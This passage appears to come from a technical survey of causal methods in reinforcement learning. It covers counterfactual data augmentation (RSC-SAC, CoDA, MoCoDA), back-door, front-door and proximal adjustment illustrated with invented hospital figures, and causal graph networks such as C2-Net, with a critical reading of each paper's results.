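- **Dark and fairly empty** (0.1, 0.2, 0.5): 0.8² / (0.6² + 0²) = 0.64 / 0.36 ≈ 1.78
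- **Slightly dimmer and busy** (0.7, 0.7, 0.3): 0.2² / (0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8

The rule replaces only the brightness, using the dark road's value. The altered state is (0.1, 0.8, 0.5), a dark, crowded road of a kind that training never included. One drawback of using a ratio is that a near-duplicate at (0.8, 0.8, 0.48) would score 0.01 / 0.0004 = 25 and beat both candidates, even though the swap would barely change the brightness.

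RSC-SAC uses the graph only to limit the predictions in step 4, not to choose what to swap, so a swap can break a real causal link as easily as a spurious correlation. For example, if the state includes both the joint angles of a robot arm and the position of its hand, changing one without the other produces a physically impossible state. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that such swaps can lower performance.

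### Results on the eight tasks

The table compares RSC-SAC with plain SAC and with SAC trained on states with added Gaussian noise, which represents ordinary robust training. As before, 1.00 is the reward of plain SAC in the nominal environment.

| Task | SAC, shifted | Noise, shifted | RSC-SAC, shifted | RSC-SAC, nominal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| CarType | 0.63 | 0.53 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
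| Lift | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Wipe | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Stack | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 1.04 |
| Door | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Behavior | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Crossing | 0.81 | 0.47 | 1.04 | 0.96 |

RSC-SAC had the highest shifted reward of the eight methods on every task. Stack and Door are the clearest tests of composition correlations, because only the arrangement of the objects changes. On both, RSC-SAC's shifted reward was much higher than plain SAC's but still well below its own nominal reward.

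Its full recovery on Behavior and Crossing is harder to attribute to removing a spurious correlation, because the shifted versions of both change a real mechanism. The altered states may have helped simply by giving the policy more varied situations to practise on.

Training with noise did worse than plain SAC on six of the eight tasks, though some of the differences were tiny. A little noise doesn't break the correlation between brightness and traffic, because a bright, crowded road stays bright and crowded. Training with noise did help when there was noise at test time. When the researchers added small random disturbances to Lift during testing, plain SAC scored 0.77, the noise-trained policy 0.96 and RSC-SAC 0.94. With disturbances ten times as large, all three scored between 0.44 and 0.51.

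Noise can be more useful when it is added to the actions. *Improving Trajectory Stitching with Flow Models* (2025) reports that adding Gaussian noise to a robot arm's actions during data collection helped a model join segments of different recorded movements. The proposed explanation, still a hypothesis, is that the noise breaks correlations between joint positions. Unlike noise added to a recorded state, action noise also leads only to states the arm can physically reach.

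### What the graph contributes

Ding and colleagues removed parts of RSC-SAC and measured the shifted reward on three tasks:

| Version | Lift | Behavior | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RSC-SAC | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Model without a graph | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| No model (recorded outcomes kept) | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.89 |

After a swap, predicting outcomes with an unrestricted model was hardly better than keeping the recorded ones. Plots of the generated data for Lift may explain this. The cubes appeared in mixed colours with or without the graph, but without it they strayed from the positions found in the real data.

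The graph makes the model sparse, so the researchers also tested whether sparsity alone could explain the gains. They trained plain SAC with a penalty on the first-layer weights of its networks, which tends to make them use fewer inputs. The penalty made the policy more robust to distraction correlations but did not help with composition correlations.

*Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains policies to produce simple, consistent trajectories. In a task where a simulated walker has to stand upright, with added state variables that the agent couldn't control, these policies earned more reward than SAC. Those variables were distractions too, so the result doesn't extend to tasks like Stack.

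### The trade-off between nominal and shifted performance

RSC-SAC lost at most 8% of plain SAC's reward in the nominal environments, but it took longer to learn. The balance between nominal reward and robustness depends on β, the share of altered data. At 1%, the policy behaved almost exactly like plain SAC and gained no robustness. As β rose, reward increased in the shifted environment and gradually declined in the nominal one. Values between 20% and 70% gave good results in both, but above about 80%, performance collapsed in both.

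Ding and colleagues attribute the collapse to an overly cautious policy. Errors in the generated data may also contribute, since at that point most of the training outcomes are predictions and many of the starting states may be impossible.

A developer can't choose β by training reward, which would favour a value close to zero. Choosing it requires at least one test environment in which the correlation is broken, so the developer needs some idea of which correlation might fail, even though RSC-SAC doesn't need that knowledge to generate its data. Anyone who wants to check these results may have to write the code, since the project page from Ding and colleagues lists it as "coming soon".

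### CoDA: recombining recorded experience

RSC-SAC needs a model because it changes a variable's current value and then has to predict what happens next. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) avoids this prediction by exchanging current and next values together. Its method, CoDA, relies on the fact that objects often don't affect one another at a given moment, even if they interact later. Any two billiard balls may collide during a game, so a graph for the whole game would connect them all, but at most moments a given ball rolls independently of the others.

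CoDA takes two recorded transitions and proceeds as follows:

1. Find the groups of variables in each transition that are not affecting one another at that moment.
2. Choose a group that is independent in both transitions, and copy its current values, next values and any associated actions from one into the other.
3. Check that the group is still independent in the new state, and discard the result if it isn't. For example, a copied ball might land against another ball.
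4. Recompute the reward for the new transition.

In the stacking task, CoDA could take the plate from a scene where it was on the right and put it into a scene where the cube and arm were on the left, as long as the plate wasn't touching the cube or arm. With n transitions that each split into m independent groups, there are up to nᵐ combinations, so a thousand transitions with two groups each could yield a million.

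Pitis and colleagues tested CoDA on a version of Pong in which an agent learned from a fixed set of recorded transitions. The state consisted of the two paddles and the ball, and a neural network learned which of them interacted. With 25,000 real transitions, the success rate was 13.2% on the real data alone, 18.5% with data from a learned transition model, and 43.8% with an equal amount of CoDA data. With 250,000 real transitions, it was 78.2% on the real data alone, 87.8% with three times as much CoDA data as real data, and 87.0% with five times as much.

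These experiments measured how well the agent learned from limited data and didn't include a correlation that broke at test time. CoDA also introduces a bias because it only creates transitions in which some objects are not interacting. Collisions and other contacts, which are often most important in robotics, therefore become rarer in the mixture. The method also depends on identifying the independent groups correctly. In a separate set of tasks with moving shapes, the agent learned faster with the true groups than with learned ones.

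### MoCoDA: choosing which combinations to generate

CoDA can't separate two groups if they share a cause, for example if one action moves both. *MoCoDA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022) removes this restriction by reintroducing a transition model. It preserves how often each combination of values occurs among a variable's direct causes, but makes the sets of causes for different variables as independent of one another as possible. The model then predicts the next state for each new combination, and the agent trains on the results.

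If half the recorded roads were bright and half were crowded, and brightness and density belonged to separate sets, each of the four combinations would make up a quarter of the new data. But combinations of rare values can be too rare. If two independent values each occur in 1% of the records, only 0.01% of the generated states contain both, so the researchers also tested rebalanced versions.

The model can predict unfamiliar combinations because each part only needs to have seen its own inputs before. The same isn't true of the policy. Two billiard balls may be rolling independently now, but the best shot can depend on a collision several seconds later. Pitis and colleagues therefore argue that the policy has to train on the new combinations, even if the model already handles them.

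In their harder test, a robot used a hook to sweep boxes across a tabletop. In the recorded data it always swept one box to a side and left the other in the middle, but the goal was to bring both to the same side. The table gives success rates for two offline learning algorithms, averaged over three training runs. "Rebalanced" means the researchers made the positions of the two boxes roughly uniformly distributed.

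| Training data | BCQ | TD3-BC |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data only | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| MoCoDA | 20.7% | 38.7% |
| MoCoDA, rebalanced | 64.7% | 84.0% |
| MoCoDA, rebalanced, with an unrestricted model | 15.3% | 26.0% |

Both the rebalancing and the causal structure made a large difference. But the researchers chose the rebalancing because they knew that the test involved two boxes, and they supplied the graph of local interactions instead of learning it.

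Ding and colleagues also ran MoCoDA on their eight tasks, where it scored between 0.01 and 0.50 in the shifted environments and only 0.41 to 0.79 in the nominal ones. They gave MoCoDA an approximate graph, so its scores mainly suggest that it is sensitive to errors in the graph. The scores don't establish that RSC-SAC would beat MoCoDA if both had the correct graph.

In a simple navigation task, Pitis and colleagues could compare the predictions directly with the true dynamics. An unrestricted model had lower error than the restricted one on the recorded data (0.14 against 0.23) but higher error on the new combinations (0.95 against 0.33).

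*WhatIf* (2026) sets out a broader version of this check for robot tasks. It uses a simulator that can change an object's mass, size or colour and produce a matching trajectory, so researchers can compare a model's prediction for the changed object with the simulator's result. It also separates models trained only on ordinary trajectories from those given matched pairs, since such pairs are much harder to obtain outside a simulator.

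*Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a causal graph of which state variables directly affect the reward, then generates new transitions by changing the other variables. This is more selective than RSC-SAC's random swaps and suits distraction correlations, such as those involving a cube's colour. The method would probably leave the correlation in Stack intact, because the positions of both the cube and the plate affect the reward.

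### Images and real robots

Ding and colleagues tested RSC-SAC only on states of 12 to 110 numbers. Swapping one pixel between two images wouldn't create a useful new scene, so methods for camera images have to edit whole objects or backgrounds. *Pose6DAug* (2026) replaces an object in recorded robot videos with another of the same type, such as one cereal box with another, and keeps the new object consistent across camera views and over time. It chooses objects that the current policy handles badly and doesn't use a causal graph.

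Image data can contain several overlapping correlations. In an experiment from *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025), every demonstration with a banana used the left camera and a yellow tablecloth, while every demonstration with a watermelon used the right camera and no tablecloth. Changing only the tablecloth would leave the camera angle as a cue to the correct fruit, so the new data would have to vary both.

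Sometimes the training data already contains the necessary examples, but in the wrong proportions. In a test from *CUPID* (2025), a real robot learned from demonstrations to take a book from a shelf. It had to pull the book out vertically if another was stacked on top and horizontally otherwise, but in the demonstrations a white background was correlated with horizontal pulling. The original policy succeeded in 44% of attempts, and it often failed because it pulled horizontally and made the upper book fall. CUPID estimates how each demonstration affects the policy's success. It singled out the horizontal pulls against a white background, and success rose to 84% after the researchers rebalanced the data. Rebalancing can't supply a combination that is missing from the data, such as the car's dark, crowded road.

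Another option is to change what the network learns from the existing images. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) trains robot policies to predict features of the future that don't depend on the visual setting. On a benchmark that changed the camera, lighting, background and sensor noise, its method had the highest average success rate of those using the same inputs. These changes all involve distractions, and a robot that had only seen the cube and plate on the same side would still need some way to learn what to do when they are on different sides.

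## Correcting for hidden causes in logged data

Rebalancing or recombining recorded experience helps only if the records correctly show what each action does. Records of someone else's decisions may not, because that person may have seen something the log omits, such as how ill a patient looked.

*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this situation as a confounded Markov decision process, in which a hidden variable can affect the action, the next state and the reward together. In the state-confounded process that RSC-SAC is based on, the hidden cause affects only the next state.

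Good logged data doesn't necessarily solve the problem of hidden causes. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) gives an example with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The agent that produced the log observed all 11 state variables, but the new agent couldn't observe the thigh joint's angle, and adding good logged data did not help it.

### The back-door adjustment

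Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them severe cases. Doctors treat 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones, with these invented results:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 225 of 450 recover (0.50) | 15 of 50 recover (0.30) |
| Mild | 45 of 50 recover (0.90) | 360 of 450 recover (0.80) |
| All | 270 of 500 recover (0.54) | 375 of 500 recover (0.75) |

Treatment helps both groups, yet the bottom row favours no treatment. A learner that sees only treatment and recovery would stop treating people.

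The quantity it needs is the recovery rate if everyone received action a, written with do(a) because the doctors' judgement no longer sets the action. Let z stand for severity. Splitting the patients by severity gives

P(r | do(a)) = Σ_z P(r | do(a), z) · P(z | do(a)).

Two facts about the graph remove the do-terms. Treatment doesn't change how severe a case was beforehand, so P(z | do(a)) = P(z). And severity is the only common cause of treatment and recovery, so among equally severe patients it makes no difference whether a doctor chose the treatment or an experimenter assigned it. This means that P(r | do(a), z) = P(r | a, z). The result is the back-door adjustment:

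P(r | do(a)) = Σ_z P(r | a, z) · P(z)

- Treatment: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70
- No treatment: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55

The raw comparison weights the severe and mild rates for treated patients by 0.9 and 0.1, because 90% of treated patients were severe.

An equivalent method, inverse probability weighting, weights each patient by 1 divided by the probability of the doctor's choice, given the patient's severity. The 225 severe patients who recovered with treatment count 1/0.9 times each, and the 45 mild patients who recovered with it count 1/0.1 = 10 times each. This gives 250 + 450 = 700 recoveries per 1,000 patients, or 0.70 again.

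Both methods need examples of each action in each group. If the doctors had treated every severe patient, the log would contain no evidence about how severe patients do without treatment. This requirement is harder to meet over long sequences of decisions. If doctors treat half the time at each of ten steps, only about one patient in 1,024 receives treatment every time, and weighting would count that patient's record 1,024 times.

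### Which variables to adjust for

The two facts used in the derivation correspond to the two conditions of the back-door criterion. A set of variables is sufficient if it contains nothing that the action affects and blocks every path between action and outcome that begins with an arrow into the action. In the severity example, that path is treatment ← severity → recovery.

Adjusting for more variables isn't always safer. If a drug works only by lowering blood pressure, treated and untreated patients with the same later blood pressure will recover equally often, so adjusting for that reading would hide the drug's benefit.

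Adjusting for a variable recorded before the treatment can also introduce bias. Suppose wealth makes treatment more likely, a gene lowers the chance of recovery, and both make referral to a specialist more likely. Even if the log omits wealth and the gene, the raw comparison of treated and untreated patients is correct, because referral is a common effect of the two and blocks the path between them. Adjusting for referral opens that path and biases the comparison.

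For a sequence of actions, Bareinboim and colleagues apply a sequential version of the criterion. At each decision, the recorded past must block every back-door path from that action to the reward, assuming later actions follow the new policy. This is weaker than requiring that actions share no hidden causes with anything else. For example, a staff shortage might prevent a treatment and delay a laboratory report. If neither the shortage nor the delay affects recovery in any other way, nobody needs to record the shortage.

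The log alone can't confirm that the graph is right. FOCUS learns its graph from the same log, but this doesn't solve the problem, because independence tests can produce false arrows when a common cause is missing from the log.

### Recovering an effect without the hidden cause

Sometimes the graph allows a correction even though the log omits the common cause of the action and the outcome. One such correction, the front-door adjustment, works when the action affects the outcome only through a recorded intermediate variable that the hidden cause doesn't affect directly.

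Suppose the hospital never recorded severity, but its treatment works only by clearing an infection. The infection clears in 75% of treated patients and 25% of untreated ones, however severe the case. The following recovery rates are consistent with the original example:

| | Infection cleared | Not cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 0.635 | 0.255 |
| Untreated | 0.915 | 0.695 |
| Average | 0.775 | 0.475 |

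Severity affects recovery, but it can be related to clearing only through treatment. Comparing patients within each row therefore isolates the effect of clearing the infection. The two rows have equal weight in the average because half the patients received treatment. The last step combines these averages with the clearing rates:

- Treatment: 0.75 × 0.775 + 0.25 × 0.475 = 0.70
- No treatment: 0.25 × 0.775 + 0.75 × 0.475 = 0.55

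These match the back-door results without any record of severity. In general, if w is the intermediate variable and a′ runs over the recorded actions, the formula is:

E[R | do(a)] = Σ_w P(w | a) · Σ_a′ E[R | w, a′] · P(a′)

Both adjustments follow from do-calculus, a set of three rules for using a graph to remove do-terms or exchange them for observations. Bareinboim and colleagues explain that the rules are complete, meaning that if no sequence of them, combined with ordinary probability, removes every do-term, then no formula can recover the effect from that graph and those data. Efficient algorithms can search for such a sequence.

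An effect is identifiable if the data and graph determine it uniquely. It is not identifiable if two models with the same graph can produce the same log but have different effects. In the clinic where physicians chose treatments by age, treatment 0 was better, although treatment 1 looked better in the records. A second clinic that assigned treatments without regard to age could produce identical records if treatment 0 never worked and treatment 1 cured 25% of patients. The best treatment differs between the two clinics, and collecting more of the same records would never distinguish them.

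The same problem arises in sequential tasks, even though the log may look normal. In one example from Bareinboim and colleagues, with two states and two actions, the confounded records satisfy the Markov property, but planning with them as if they came from an ordinary Markov decision process gives the wrong action in both states.

### Bounds, and combining the log with experiments

When the effect isn't identifiable, the log may still limit how large or small it can be. For a reward between 0 and 1, let p be the share of records in which someone chose action a, and m the average reward in those records. The remaining cases might all have had reward 0 under a, or all reward 1, so

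m·p ≤ E[R | do(a)] ≤ m·p + 1 − p.

In the hospital example without severity data, treatment could have a recovery rate anywhere from 0.27 to 0.77, and no treatment anywhere from 0.375 to 0.875. The true values, 0.70 and 0.55, lie inside these ranges. Such ranges always overlap, because the upper bound for one action is at least the share of cases that received some other action, and no other action's lower bound can exceed that share. These bounds alone therefore can't show that one action is better than another.

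An analyst can narrow the ranges by assuming a limit on the hidden cause's influence, an approach called sensitivity analysis. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues describe a version in which a parameter Γ sets this limit. A value of 1 means no hidden confounding, and larger values give wider ranges. The analyst can then report how strong the confounding would have to be to change the decision, but needs outside knowledge to judge whether confounding that strong is plausible.

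The bounds are more useful when the agent can also run experiments. The standard upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) gives each action an optimistic estimate of its reward, tries the action with the highest estimate, and lowers the estimates as evidence accumulates. Bareinboim and colleagues compare two ways of using the logged data in UCB. UCB⁻ treats the data as experimental results, while UCB⁺ uses it only to keep each optimistic estimate within the bounds above.

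They tested both on 5,000 logged cases from the clinic, varying Δ, which is how far treatment 1's true recovery rate falls below treatment 0's rate of 0.4. With Δ = 0.1, UCB⁻ favoured the worse treatment and remained biased through all 10,000 new trials. Ordinary UCB, which ignored the log, identified the better treatment after relatively few trials.

UCB⁺ avoided this harm, but it benefited from the log only when the bounds were informative. With Δ = 0.3, the upper bound for treatment 1 was 0.3, below the 0.4 that treatment 0 achieves, so the agent settled on treatment 0 almost immediately. With Δ = 0.1, the upper bound was 0.5, and UCB⁺ performed about as well as ordinary UCB. The guarantee that UCB⁺ does no worse than ordinary UCB depends on accurate bounds, which require plenty of logged data.

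Comparing the log with randomized trials can also reveal confounding that the log alone can't. If an action's average reward differs between the two by more than chance would explain, and conditions haven't otherwise changed, the log is confounded.

### Proxies for the hidden cause

Logged data may include a variable that correlates with a hidden cause, called a proxy. Adjusting for the proxy as if it were the cause itself can leave most of the bias in place.

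Suppose the hospital has a nurse's rating that matches the true severity 80% of the time. Adjusting for the rating gives 0.57 for treatment and 0.72 for no treatment, so treatment still wrongly looks worse. With a rating that is right 95% of the time, treatment looks only slightly better, at 0.64 against 0.63. The adjustment falls short because patients with the same rating still differ in severity, and doctors treat the sicker ones more often.

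Proximal causal inference uses two proxies to correct for this error. *ProximalFM* (2026) describes their roles: one may be directly related to the treatment decision, and the other may directly influence the outcome. In the hospital, let Z and W be two independent ratings, each right 80% of the time, that affect neither the treatment nor the recovery. The method looks for a function h(W) whose average matches the recovery rate of treated patients at each value of Z:

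- Z high: 0.511 = 0.784·h(high) + 0.216·h(low)
- Z low: 0.623 = 0.615·h(high) + 0.385·h(low)

The coefficients are the shares of treated patients with each value of W, so everything except h comes from the log. The solution is about 0.37 for h(high) and 1.03 for h(low). h isn't a probability, so it can exceed 1. Half of all patients have a high W rating, so averaging h over everyone gives 0.70, the correct rate for treatment. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 0.55.

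If Z carried little information about severity, the two equations would be nearly identical and small sampling errors would greatly change the answer. Jung (2026), in *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding*, identifies this instability as a weakness of existing methods, especially with many proxies. Jung's method instead learns a short summary of the recorded variables that makes the treatment groups comparable, without assigning a role to each proxy.

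Choosing the proxies is difficult too. *Proximal Causal Learning under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) points out that existing methods assume someone already knows which proxies are valid, and proposes learning them from the recorded variables. For sequential decisions, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) uses proximal methods to compute the rewards that planning needs. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that even with suitable proxies, the ranges for a policy's value are wider than they would be without confounding.

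### PACE: a policy that receives a proxy

Da Costa Cunha and colleagues, who also built CausalPPO, propose a simpler use of a single proxy. Their method, PACE, gives the proxy z to the policy as an extra input and trains a separate model to predict the reward from the state, action and proxy.

PACE was tested in three simulated tasks: choosing a drug dose, a price and an advertising bid. In the dosing task, the best dose is 1 − U, where U is the patient's hidden sensitivity. The simulated doctor relies on a biased estimate of U, while the log contains an unbiased but noisy proxy. Across the three tasks, PACE earned an average reward of 0.712, 65% more than the 0.432 earned by a policy without the proxy. Its average error in estimating a policy's value was about 0.20, compared with 0.39, but the correlation between estimated and actual values was only about 0.17.

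The higher reward doesn't show that PACE corrected for confounding. Its policy learns by imitation, minimizing the squared difference between its action and the recorded one. The reward model only evaluates the finished policy. A policy without the proxy can't distinguish between patients, so it has to give everyone much the same dose. PACE has more information and can vary the dose, but it can still copy the doctor's systematic mistakes.

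In the hospital example, an imitation policy given the 80% rating would learn to treat about 74% of patients rated severe and 26% of those rated mild, because the doctors did. The best policy treats everyone. PACE would behave the same way if the treatment were harmful.

### Inferring the hidden cause from the trajectory

If a hidden cause stays fixed for a whole episode, the agent may be able to work it out from what happens. A card player who has seen many low cards can infer something about the rest of the deck. CAE-PPO, also from da Costa Cunha and colleagues, does this in four steps:

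1. At the start of an episode, the environment sets a hidden variable U to 0 or 1, which determines the best way to act.
2. A recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of a sequence, reads the states, actions and rewards so far and estimates U.
3. The policy and the value function both receive this estimate.
4. PPO updates the policy using advantages calculated for the estimated U, so a bad outcome under unfavourable conditions counts less against the action.

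The table gives performance in the four test environments. The oracle is a version of PPO that receives the true U.

| Environment | PPO | CAE-PPO | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit (repeated choice between options) | 86.7 | 99.4 | 98.9 |
| Bandit with noisier hints | 60.1 | 99.7 | 98.5 |
| FrozenLake (finding a safe path) | 73.5 | 96.6 | 98.3 |
| Blackjack | 78.3 | 99.2 | 98.7 |

By the end of an episode, the network identified U correctly every time, although each hint was only about 55–65% accurate. Combining hints can't fully explain this. If the 12 hints in the first bandit task were independent and each 65% accurate, a majority vote would be right only about 85% of the time. The network also receives the rewards, which probably reveal whether an action suited the hidden condition.

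A larger problem is that the network trains on the true value of U after every episode, which is available in a simulator but not in a real log where U is hidden. If the log did contain U, an analyst could use the back-door adjustment directly. Without these labels, a model would have to infer a hidden variable from patterns in the data, and Jung warns that bias remains when the inferred variable doesn't match the real cause.

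CAE-PPO also has two advantages over ordinary PPO, a memory of the episode and the labels, so comparing them doesn't show how much each advantage contributes. Testing a recurrent policy trained without labels would help separate the two effects. The agent also chooses its own actions in these tasks, so the tasks test how well it copes with missing information, which is easier than learning from another decision maker's confounded records.

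### Recommendation from logged data

Recommender systems often learn from logs because experimenting on users can be costly or annoy them. *Policy-Guided Causal State Representation for Offline Reinforcement Learning Recommendation* (Wang, Chen and Yao, 2025) presents PGCR, a two-stage method for finding the parts of a user's recorded state that affect the reward, such as a rating or a click.

In the first stage, a "causal agent" learns to produce modified versions of a state that keep the relevant parts:

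1. An expert policy, trained beforehand, takes an action in the original state and receives a reward.
2. The causal agent takes a different action, and the state that follows becomes the modified state.
3. The expert repeats its original action in the modified state and receives another reward.
4. The causal agent earns exp(−λW), where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two reward distributions (roughly, how far one must be shifted to match the other) and λ controls the sensitivity.

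If the rewards stay similar, the method treats whatever changed in the state as irrelevant. In the second stage, an encoder learns to give the original and modified states nearly the same representation. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on these representations.

The table gives DDPG's total reward per episode in environments built from film ratings, product ratings and two sets of video data. DDPG is one of three algorithms that Wang, Chen and Yao tested. For the middle column, they replaced the causal agent's modified states with random ones.

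| Dataset | DDPG alone | With random states | With PGCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 9.37 | 9.93 | 13.07 |
| Coat | 16.33 | 17.02 | 19.43 |
| KuaiRec | 9.22 | 10.42 | 14.23 |
| KuaiRand | 1.42 | 1.64 | 2.03 |

PGCR raised total reward by 16% to 79% across all three algorithms and four datasets. Random states produced only a small part of the gain, so the choice of modified states mattered. But the results varied widely. On MovieLens-1M, the reported spread was 4.49 for DDPG alone and 3.55 with PGCR, about as large as the difference in reward between the two.

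PGCR doesn't correct for hidden causes. Its proof that the effects are identifiable assumes the recorded state satisfies the back-door criterion, which rules out an unrecorded mood or event that influences both what the system recommended and how the user responded. The first stage also needs rewards for modified states that may never appear in the log. The expert gets these rewards by interacting with the environment, so a company with only a fixed log would first need a simulator of its users. A simulator fitted to confounded records could reproduce their bias.

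## Using graph neural networks to represent causes

The methods so far mostly describe a state as a fixed list of variables. A busy junction is hard to describe this way because vehicles come and go, and each one reacts to its neighbours. Researchers often represent scenes like this as a graph, with a node for each vehicle and an edge between vehicles that may interact, and process the graph with a graph neural network.

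### Message passing among three cars

Suppose cars A, B and C are driving in a line, with A in front. Edges join A to B and B to C. A brakes, so its node starts at 1 and the others at 0. In each round, every car keeps half its own number and adds half the average of its neighbours' numbers:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| After round 2 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

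After two rounds, C's number reflects A's braking, even though no edge joins A and C. A real graph neural network passes lists of numbers and learns how to combine them, but information still travels one edge per round.

Every node uses the same learned functions, so one network can handle three cars or fifteen, in any order. The same design suits teams of robots and power grids. Simple averaging gives every neighbour the same weight. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026) explains that graph attention networks instead learn a weight for each neighbour, so an agent can draw more on the informative ones.

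*Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks* (2026) describes graph attention as a way to learn correlations among neighbouring nodes, but a neighbour can be informative without being a cause.

### How messages carry a spurious correlation

Suppose two cars in adjacent lanes always stop for the same red light, and the graph joins them with an edge because they are close together. A network driving one car can then learn to brake whenever the other brakes, and it will stop in the middle of the road when the other pulls over to park. *CARGO* (2026), on cooperative driving, notes more generally that shared conditions can correlate vehicles' behavior without direct influence between them.

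Learning the edges from data can still produce false ones. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) applies causal discovery to agents that share a hidden intention, and finds false edges between events in the same step. It deletes all same-step edges and keeps those that run forward in time, a rule it calls a heuristic. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) explains that false edges can also arise because an agent's view of its teammates helps to predict their actions, even when the agent has no effect on them.

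*Graph Neural Network Causal Explanation via Neural Causal Models* (2024) proves that for any graph neural network on a given graph, there is a structural causal model with a matching structure. If the given graph connects brightness to traffic density, the matching causal model does too, so the theorem doesn't establish that the connection is causal.

In an image task from *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026), the nodes are patches of handwritten digits, and colour predicts the digit during training. Accuracy is excellent when the colour is predictive and close to random when it is removed. *CGRL* (2026) aims to limit such failures with a learned soft mask that weakens suspect messages in every round.

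Ding, Lin and colleagues used a plain graph network as a baseline in the GRADER experiments, but its low reward on Unlock-S, where the correlation between key and door breaks, is not similar evidence. The network earned 3.4 both there and on Unlock-I, where nothing changes, so it had never learned the task. In Stack, where it did learn something, its reward fell from 45.7 to 39.0 when the correlation broke, a drop of less than one standard deviation.

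### C2-Net: rescaling a robot's actions

*Causal Correction and Compensation Network for Robotics* (2025) presents C2-Net, which adjusts the actions of an already trained policy:

1. Conditional independence tests on recorded transitions propose edges from the current state and action to the next state and reward.
2. A graph network passes messages along these edges, and a small second network scores them. Training makes the predicted long-term return match the return the robot actually received, with a sparsity penalty on the edges.
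3. The method reduces the scores to one number cᵢ for each of the d components of the action, such as the torque at one joint. It then converts them to positive weights wᵢ that add up to 1.
4. Each component of the policy's action is multiplied by a factor that depends on its weight:

aᵢ(corrected) = aᵢ(raw) · [1 + α(wᵢ − 1/d)]

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. For a robot with three joints, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α = 1, the factors are about 1.17, 0.97 and 0.87, so the correction strengthens the first torque and weakens the other two.

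The researchers tested C2-Net on three standard simulated robots and on AzureLoong, a simulated humanoid. The table gives the increase in average return over the uncorrected policy.

| Task | PPO policy | SAC policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 14.6% or 20.2% | 20.2% or 14.6% |
| Walker2d | 44.9% | 18.5% |
| Humanoid | 9.9% | 22.3% |
| AzureLoong | 3.6% | Not tested |

The paper swaps the two Hopper results between its results section and its discussion. The AzureLoong gain is also doubtful. The paper reports a difference of 0.0109 ± 0.0091 with p < 0.0001, but if the second figure is a standard error, as is usual, the difference is only 1.2 standard errors from zero and could easily be due to chance. However, the corrected AzureLoong robot walked forward, whereas the original mostly stepped in place.

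#### Causal effects or predictive importance?

The C2-Net paper defines an action's influence causally, as the change in the next state or reward when an intervention replaces that action with another. But C2-Net rescales actions with weights from a network fitted to recorded returns, and a good fit shows only that the weights are useful for prediction. If a policy always bends the knee and ankle together, the network can predict the return equally well from either torque, even if only the knee torque affects it. The paper describes C2-Net as amplifying the action components "positively correlated with forward distance".

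Even a true causal weight would not be enough, because the influence measure has no sign. A torque may strongly affect the return by making the robot fall, and C2-Net would then strengthen it. The formula also limits how much the method can suppress a dangerous action. No factor can fall below 1 − 1/d, where d is the number of torques, so on Humanoid, which has 17, the correction can weaken a torque by at most 6% and can never reverse it.

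The researchers checked the graph itself only in the game LunarLander, where it predicted the next state and reward more accurately than two alternatives. None of the tests deliberately broke a correlation. They show higher returns in familiar conditions, but the cause of the gain is unclear. The Walker2d policies had not finished training, so more ordinary training might have produced some of the same gain. The researchers also didn't try random weights of the same size, which would have shown whether the choice of joints mattered. A direct test would be to restart the simulator from the same state, change one torque at a time, and compare the change in return with C2-Net's weights.

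### Separating causal features in multi-vehicle driving

*Causal-Inspired Multi-Agent Decision-Making via Graph Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to remove spurious features from the policy's inputs, which C2-Net leaves unchanged. The method is also called CGRL but is unrelated to the 2026 one. It controls a single car at a junction without traffic lights, where the other 15 vehicles follow a standard model of human driving.

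Each node holds a vehicle's position, velocity and heading. An edge joins two vehicles when they are less than 10 metres apart in one direction and 30 in the other. An autoencoder compresses this graph into hidden features, which the method divides into a causal part, Z_c, and a spurious part, Z_s. Training minimizes

−I(Z_c; A* | Z_s) + I(Z_c; Z_s) + λ₁·L + λ₂·‖A_c‖/‖A‖

where I is mutual information and A* is the best driving action. The first term rewards causal features that help predict this action once the spurious ones are known. The second penalizes any dependence between the two parts. L measures how badly the autoencoder represents the original graph, and the last term favours a new graph A_c with fewer or weaker edges than the original graph A. A graph network receives the result and chooses whether to accelerate, slow down or hold speed.

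The six baselines combined graph networks with versions of deep Q-learning. The closest one used the same two kinds of graph layer and the same learning algorithm, but not the separation step. The table gives collision rates over 2,000 test episodes.

| Manoeuvre | With separation | Closest baseline | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 13.50% | 20.15% | 19.40% |
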